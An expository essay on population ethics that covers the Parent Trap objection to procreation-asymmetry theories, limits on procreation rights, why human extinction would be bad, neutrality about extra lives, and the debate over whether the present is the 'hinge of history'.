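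Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. Having a child, even a miserable one, would still meet her emotional needs. If she takes a cure before conceiving, her child, Pebbles, will be happy, but the cure will leave Wilma much worse off physically and financially. Campbell and Kaczmarek give the options these welfare levels:

| Wilma's choice | Wilma | Pebbles | People who count if she makes it | Best total for them | Shortfall |
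|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | does not exist | Wilma | 12 (child without the cure) | 2 |
| Child without the cure | 12 | −1 | Wilma and Pebbles | 12 (child with the cure) | 1 |
| Child with the cure | 2 | 10 | Wilma and Pebbles | 12 (child with the cure) | 0 |

If Wilma stays childless, she acts wrongly, because she is the only person who counts and she would have been better off with a miserable child. If she has Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles counts too, and this is also wrong because their total is 11 when it would have been 12 with the cure. She does the best she could for the people who count only if she takes the cure and has Pebbles. She must therefore have a happy child at great sacrifice to herself, merely because she could have had a miserable one. Spencer offers two ways to complete his theory for cases where no option passes both tests. On the first, if Wilma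 stays childless, everything she could have done is wrong. On the second, she must choose the option with the smallest shortfall, which is again the cure.

Nothing depends on the exact numbers. Let *i* be what a parent gains by having the badly-off child instead of none, *j* what she loses by having the well-off child instead of none, and *k* how much better off the child is in the good case than in the bad one. According to Campbell and Kaczmarek, the trap closes whenever *k* > *i* + *j*. For Wilma, 11 is greater than 2 + 8. (Strictly, the well-off child's welfare must also be at least *j*. Otherwise having no child gives the highest total even when we count the child, and the cure is wrong too.)

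They also describe a more realistic case. A couple in a poor country would be happier with a child than without one, but the child would be better off with distant relatives in a rich country than with the couple. If the child's gain is large enough, the theories imply that the couple must have the child and send it away rather than remain childless.

A critic might say that Wilma may stay childless only because people are allowed to give extra weight to their own welfare, and that a choice-dependent theory could add such a permission. Campbell and Kaczmarek reply by imagining that a stranger decides instead. It still seems permissible for the stranger not to create Pebbles when creating her would make Wilma worse off, even though the stranger's own welfare is not at stake.

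Another objection is that the permission to stay childless, which supporters of the asymmetry want to protect, can be impossible to use. If there were no cure, some theories would require Wilma to have the miserable child, since she would gain 2 and Pebbles would lose only 1. Suppose she can stay childless only by first destroying the cure. Destroying it seems fine as a step towards a permissible end, but once it is gone, these theories no longer permit her to stay childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek say that supporters of the asymmetry should either accept this result or reject the assumptions behind it. The obvious assumption to reject is that a small gain for Wilma can require her to create a miserable child.

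They try to repair Spencer's theory. One repair makes every option permissible when none passes both tests, so Wilma may stay childless. But suppose her only options are to have no child, which leaves her welfare at 10, or to have a child whose welfare is −1,000, which raises her own to 11. Having the child fails a test because, if she has it, having no child would have been better for the two of them. Having no child also fails a test, because Wilma would then be the only one to consider, and she would have been better off with the child. Since neither option passes both tests, the repair permits both, so Wilma may create a hellish life to gain one point of welfare. A more complicated repair has the same result.

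None of these arguments refutes the asymmetry. Persson wasn't defending it, and it could be true even if Frick and the choice-dependent theorists are all wrong about why. Other theories even handle Wilma's case well. For instance, a theory that minimizes harm could measure harm by how much worse each person fares than they could have. Staying childless harms Wilma by 2, having the child without the cure harms Pebbles by 11, and taking the cure harms Wilma by 10, so on this theory staying childless is right. Campbell and Kaczmarek don't endorse this theory or its rivals, which have problems of their own. They say that if every adequate account of the asymmetry faces devastating objections, accepting the asymmetry means accepting an account that faces them, and those unwilling to do so should reject the asymmetry.

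Philosophers also keep producing new defences of the asymmetry. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a single explanation for both puzzles. Tamras (2025), in *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions*, argues that a possible child's well-being is not itself a reason for or against having the child, but can strengthen or disable other reasons. Pummer keeps the asymmetry and holds that we can be required to create people whose lives contain less suffering instead of different people who would suffer more. The repeated failure of such explanations might be evidence against the asymmetry, but only weak evidence, because every general theory in the field has implications that are hard to believe.

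### How many children could everyone have a right to?

Many people want children, and most of us think they have a right to decide how many, even if there is no moral reason to create happy people. A United Nations conference in 1994 described this as a basic right of all couples and individuals. Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022), in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, argue that people can't all have a right to as many children as they choose. If everyone has a right to some number of children, that number can't exceed the replacement level of slightly more than two per woman.

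Their premise is that growth above that level cannot last, even if families are much smaller than the three-child ones in the earlier example. With 2.2 children per woman and 30 years between generations, the population grows by ln(2.2/2)/30, or about 0.32% a year, according to the Institute for Futures Studies preprint. At that rate, eight billion people would become about 190 billion in a thousand years. The exact number of people the Earth can support doesn't affect the conclusion, because raising the limit tenfold would allow fewer than six more generations of three-child families.

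This is a claim about rights, not a forecast. Many developed countries have had fertility below replacement for decades, according to *Replacement Fertility* (2024), and the number of countries with policies to raise the birth rate grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015.

Campbell and colleagues draw two constraints from the premise. One, the **compossibility constraint**, is that people's rights must be able to exist together. Two people can't each have a right to more than half of a cake, if such a right means that nobody may get in the way. Likewise, if enough people have three children, others will be unable to. One might object that this also rules out a right to choose one's career or spouse, since other people's choices can get in the way. Campbell and colleagues answer that these are only liberties, which don't oblige others to keep out of the way, and that each generation brings new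 opportunities to marry. They leave open whether someone defending a right to unlimited procreation could avoid the problem by qualifying the right or by denying that rights must be compossible.

They put more weight on the **egalitarian constraint**. If early generations grow, later ones must have fewer children, and the authors think this inequality is unjust. They treat opportunities to procreate as a finite resource, like timber or coal, and think each generation should leave enough for the next. Having more than two children need not be wrong, but they suggest regarding it as a privilege rather than a right.

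The argument supports a limit on a generation's average more directly than a limit on each woman. A family with four children need not push the average above the limit if enough other people have one child or none, and many people now want few children. The egalitarian constraint does have an advantage in dealing with the non-identity problem. If people today had fewer children, most of those alive in a few centuries would be different individuals, so it is hard to say that large families now make them worse off. Under the egalitarian constraint, it is enough that later people have fewer opportunities than earlier people had, even if large families don't make them worse off.

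Deciding who should make up for the inequality is harder. The paper mentions a "Procreators Pay Principle", modelled on the idea that polluters should pay, but raises problems with applying it, since people often have large families because of culture, need or excusable ignorance.

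## Why would human extinction be bad, and is the present a decisive time?

Whether we have reason to create happy people matters most in practice for judging how bad human extinction would be. If everyone died next year, eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and a much larger number might never live at all. Campbell does not seem to have written a paper devoted to extinction or commented publicly on AI safety, so we can only ask what follows from his other arguments. But two papers in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), the climate programme's fifth volume, deal with extinction directly, and Campbell wrote a 2025 article with five co-authors on whether we live at a decisive time.

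### Killing 99% of people, or everyone

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilization that might last for a very long time.

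Suppose that each of the eight billion people alive will have a lifetime welfare of 50 if there is peace, or 10 if the war kills them. Suppose also that a trillion people will live later, all with a welfare of 50, unless humanity dies out. Assume that the 99% war doesn't change that number and that its survivors still have a welfare of 50. The 99% war then reduces total welfare by about 317 billion. Killing the last 80 million people removes only about 3 billion more, but on the total view we also lose 50 trillion because the later people never exist. The step from 99% to 100% is therefore about 158 times as bad as the step from peace to 99%. If happy lives that never begin are no loss, the second step is only one ninety-ninth as bad as the first.

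Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry still has to count miserable future lives. If one in a hundred of the trillion later people would have a life at −50, extinction would prevent 500 billion points of misery. The people now alive would together lose only 320 billion points, so if we add these up, extinction is better than peace. A defender of the asymmetry could answer that killing people violates their rights, but this doesn't explain why we should deflect an asteroid. A better answer is that happy lives can make up for miserable ones but add nothing beyond that, in which case happy lives that have not begun would matter a good deal.

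Bykvist and Campbell hold that we can have a reason to create someone because her life would be good for her, but they don't say how strong that reason is. With a future this large, even a very weak reason is enough to make the last step worse than the first. In the original example, all the later lives are happy. If we count each point in those lives at a hundredth of its full value, the last step still loses 503 billion points, compared with 317 billion for the first. This assumes that we may add up small reasons across a trillion people, which a contractualist like Scanlon would deny.

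Under the 2021 statement on the Repugnant Conclusion, Campbell can still reject what the total view implies about extinction for other reasons. He could object, for instance, that the view treats the absence of a happy life as no less important than the loss of one.

### Can we be neutral about extra lives?

The philosopher Kieran Setiya has objected to longtermism, arguing that extra happy lives don't in themselves make the world better. Katie Steele, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls this view **neutrality**. If it is right, a small risk of extinction doesn't outweigh every other concern. But in "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", Steele argues that neutrality does much less to block longtermist conclusions than its supporters hope.

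John Broome interprets neutrality about adding a happy person as **incommensurability**, meaning that neither the world with her nor the same world without her is better, and they aren't equally good either. He rules out equal goodness because we could add her at wellbeing level 4 or at level 5. If both results were as good as not adding her, they would be as good as each other, but level 5 is better for her and nobody is worse off.

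On this interpretation, extra lives can cancel out losses to other people. If two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4, neutrality implies that adding a third person at 1 makes things no worse. Changing the levels so that all three are at 3 then seems to be an improvement, because there is more welfare and more equality. Three people at 3 therefore can't be worse than the original pair, even though one of the original people has lost a point. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because the added life cancels out that loss.

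Steele extends the point to the whole human future. Adding enough people can swallow a loss of any size, so a supporter of neutrality can't say that huge sacrifices today for a longer future would make things worse overall.

Extra lives can cancel out gains in the same way, which leads to a strange result in Parfit's comparison. In the numerical example, the war that kills everyone leaves eight billion people with lives at 10. By neutrality, adding a trillion blissful people at 90 would make that world no better. Peace would result in the same number of people as in this larger world, but with everyone at 50. Compared with the larger world, eight billion people gain 40 points each and a trillion people lose 40 each, so peace is worse. Since the larger world is no better than extinction, peace can't be better than extinction either.

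This argument assumes that no life is too good to be neutral, and that of two populations of the same size, the one with the higher average wellbeing is better. Steele thinks the first assumption causes most of the trouble. If only modestly happy lives were neutral, adding lives would cancel out less of the gains or losses from other changes, but lives above that limit would make the world better, and the view would be closer to the total view. Frick instead resists the argument by letting the comparison between two options depend on which other options are available.

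Steele concludes that the total view plays a "relatively minor role" in the case for longtermism. This seems overstated. On the total view, we have a strong reason to prevent extinction, while on neutrality, as she acknowledges, large sacrifices to prevent it are permissible but not required. A government deciding how to spend its budget would care about that difference. But her argument succeeds against anyone who appeals to neutrality as common sense, because it is surely common sense that peace is better than extinction.

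She finds it troubling to divert large resources from present injustice and climate change, and she is not campaigning for longtermism. But she thinks critics should argue about the facts. For example, spending on extinction risk might not reduce it, or might make a lasting tyranny more likely. Building good institutions might help people who are bound to exist and also make human survival somewhat more likely, in which case even a supporter of the total view might prefer it. Critics also cannot use neutrality to dismiss worries about the *quality* of future lives, such as the worry that artificial superintelligence could enable a tyranny lasting for ages.

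### What we might owe to the dead

Patrick Kaczmarek (Campbell's co-author on the Parent Trap) and SJ Beard argue that we have a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't rely on any duty to create happy people. Many of our ancestors made great sacrifices for later generations, for example by fighting for democracy or freeing slaves. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that we wrong these people if we squander what they gave us, and that letting humanity die out would squander it.

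In their main example, a stranger named Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, even if Michael never finds out and is no worse off for it. Kaczmarek and Beard generalize that if someone reasonably makes a great sacrifice, beyond the call of duty, to enable another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

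Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that no one can betray a trust without a prior agreement, and we have no agreement with the dead. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they renovate their kitchen instead, she thinks they betray no trust. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that trust, in their sense, is an expectation that people will respond to moral reasons, which requires no agreement. They think the neighbours do betray a trust, but may be justified because giving up the kitchen is too much to ask.

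She also asks how much we would have to do to make a past sacrifice worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that it is a matter of degree, and that it is always better to make a sacrifice more worthwhile, within limits set by the burden on us. But if every further happy life makes past sacrifices more worthwhile, we seem to owe it to the dead to have more children whenever the burden on us is small. People who accept the asymmetry, whom Kaczmarek and Beard hope to persuade, will not like that conclusion.

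Finneron-Burns's other main objection is that the argument begs the question by assuming that existence can benefit future people. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption but say it is harmless, because creating someone can be good for her without being *better* for her than never existing, as Bykvist and Campbell also think. They point out that many of us are grateful to those who worked to prevent nuclear war during the Cold War, although we would never have been born if a nuclear war had happened. They argue that the benefit to future people matters morally because past people sacrificed something to make it possible, and they don't claim that the benefit is a moral reason by itself.

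This reply seems reasonable, but it also shows that the argument can only partly explain why extinction would be bad. If our ancestors had never had to sacrifice anything for us, our extinction would not squander any sacrifice, but it would presumably still be terrible.

### The hinge of history

In 2011 Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought our new powers made the next few centuries the most dangerous and decisive in human history, and that if we survived them, our descendants could spread through the galaxy. He gave almost no argument for this. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a leading longtermist, examines the claim in a chapter of *Ethics and Existence*, one of the books Campbell co-edited.

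*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) describes two outlooks that might support Parfit. On the **Time of Perils** view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. On the **Value Lock-In** view, some technology, most likely AI more intelligent than humans, will soon allow whoever controls it, or the AI itself, to fix the values that govern the rest of the future.

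He then defines the **influentialness** of a time as how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He chose this definition because it bears on whether altruists should give now or later. Money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who wants to improve the distant future needs a special reason to spend it today, such as an unusually good opportunity.

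MacAskill thinks we are quite unlikely to be living at the most influential time. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there might be a trillion trillion people to come. He argues that before we look at particular evidence, we should regard ourselves as a random sample of them. The chance that we are among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. He also argues from the historical trend. An educated European in 1600 knew little science, had many terrible moral beliefs and could do little to shape the distant future. We can do more, and people who know more than we do will probably be able to do more still.

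Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that the first argument addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when our survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that the trillion trillion later people will exist, so if we knew that we were at the hinge in his sense, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

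Saying only that the *expected* number of later people is enormous doesn't fix MacAskill's argument, because we then have to average our chance of being among the top million over all the possible sizes of the future population, including the small ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. A million people are one in 7,700 of them, and a tenth of that is one in 77,000. This possibility alone makes the chance about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure.

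One in 77,000 is still small, largely because only a million of the people now alive could be in the top million. If we compare generations instead of individuals, the same assumption gives at least a 10% chance that ours is the most influential one left, since it might be the only one left. Being the most influential for that reason isn't an interesting way to be at the hinge of history, but a 10% chance of being the last generation would be an excellent reason to act.

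Mogensen also finds the argument from history unreliable, because MacAskill never clearly separates spending from investing. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of altruists as investment, but apparently treats a European's chance in 1600 to shape lasting religious values as direct spending. Defining investment as using resources for the sake of the distant future would make everything a longtermist recommends an investment, so the question of whether to spend or invest would disappear. Until someone clearly distinguishes the two, it is hard to tell whether influence has been rising at all.

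### How much the time of perils matters

Jebari and Adler, two of Campbell's co-authors on the 2025 hinge article, have defended something close to Parfit's view, though Campbell does not necessarily share their position. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), they argue that the risk of extinction is higher now than it has ever been, but will fall permanently to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

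The second half of this claim greatly affects how much longer humanity could expect to survive if this century's risk were eliminated. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse at one in six this century. If it stayed at one in six per century, Jebari and Adler calculate, there would be an 84% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Humanity would survive five more full centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk would raise the average to six. If the risk instead fell to one in 100,000 per century from the next century on, eliminating this century's risk would add almost 17,000 centuries on average.

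Jebari and Adler expect the risk to fall because they think a world system of governance will emerge, either a single state or a looser set of institutions with the authority to settle conflicts. They draw on several theories of international relations. Some realists, who think states act mainly for their own security, argue that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to remain without a common authority. Alexander Wendt argues that states also want recognition from other states, that only a world state could secure it, and that one will probably exist within about 200 years. A world system of governance would make war between great powers less likely, weaken arms races in AI and biological weapons, and help countries cooperate against pandemics and asteroids.

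These are plausible reasons to expect some reduction in risk, though a world state could also become the lasting tyranny that worries Steele. The case for astronomical value depends on the size of the reduction, which Jebari and Adler admit is hard to predict. If the risk fell only to one in 100 per century, eliminating this century's risk would add about 17 centuries instead of 17,000.

### Acting without a hinge

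*When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?* (Roussos, Adler and colleagues, 2025), Campbell's own contribution to this debate, is more sceptical. It takes six definitions of the hinge from philosophers, futurists and activists, adds a seventh based on decision theory, and assesses whether each puts human agency at the centre, is relevant to decisions, and has implications for the use of resources. None fully passes all three tests. Campbell and his co-authors grant that the metaphor is rhetorically powerful, but they find that attempts to make it precise either give no practical guidance or remain too vague.

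A single definition might struggle to pass all three. For example, if an asteroid that nobody could deflect were about to hit the Earth, the coming year would be decisive for the whole future even though no human choice would be. MacAskill avoids this problem by defining influence in terms of what people can do with their resources, but his definition then depends on the distinction between spending and investing, which Mogensen finds unclear.

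Roussos and colleagues conclude that existing risks deserve urgent attention whether or not our time is unique, and that we should focus on particular risks and decisions. The expected death toll supports them. A 1% risk of killing all eight billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths, which is just as bad even if a later century will be more dangerous. People who see no loss in happy lives never being lived still have a strong reason to reduce such a risk.

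MacAskill's question about when to give still matters, because someone with a fixed sum needs to know whether it would do more good later. But she can answer it without ranking the present against all of history, since she only has to compare the opportunities she has now with those her money could fund in future, allowing for the chance that nobody will be around to spend it.

Calling the present the hinge of history may make people care, but it may not be the best way to win their support. In Campbell's survey on global warming and public debt, trust in politics mattered more than worry. If people respond to extinction risks in the same way, telling them that they live at the most dangerous moment in history may achieve less than giving them reason to believe that the proposed policies would work.
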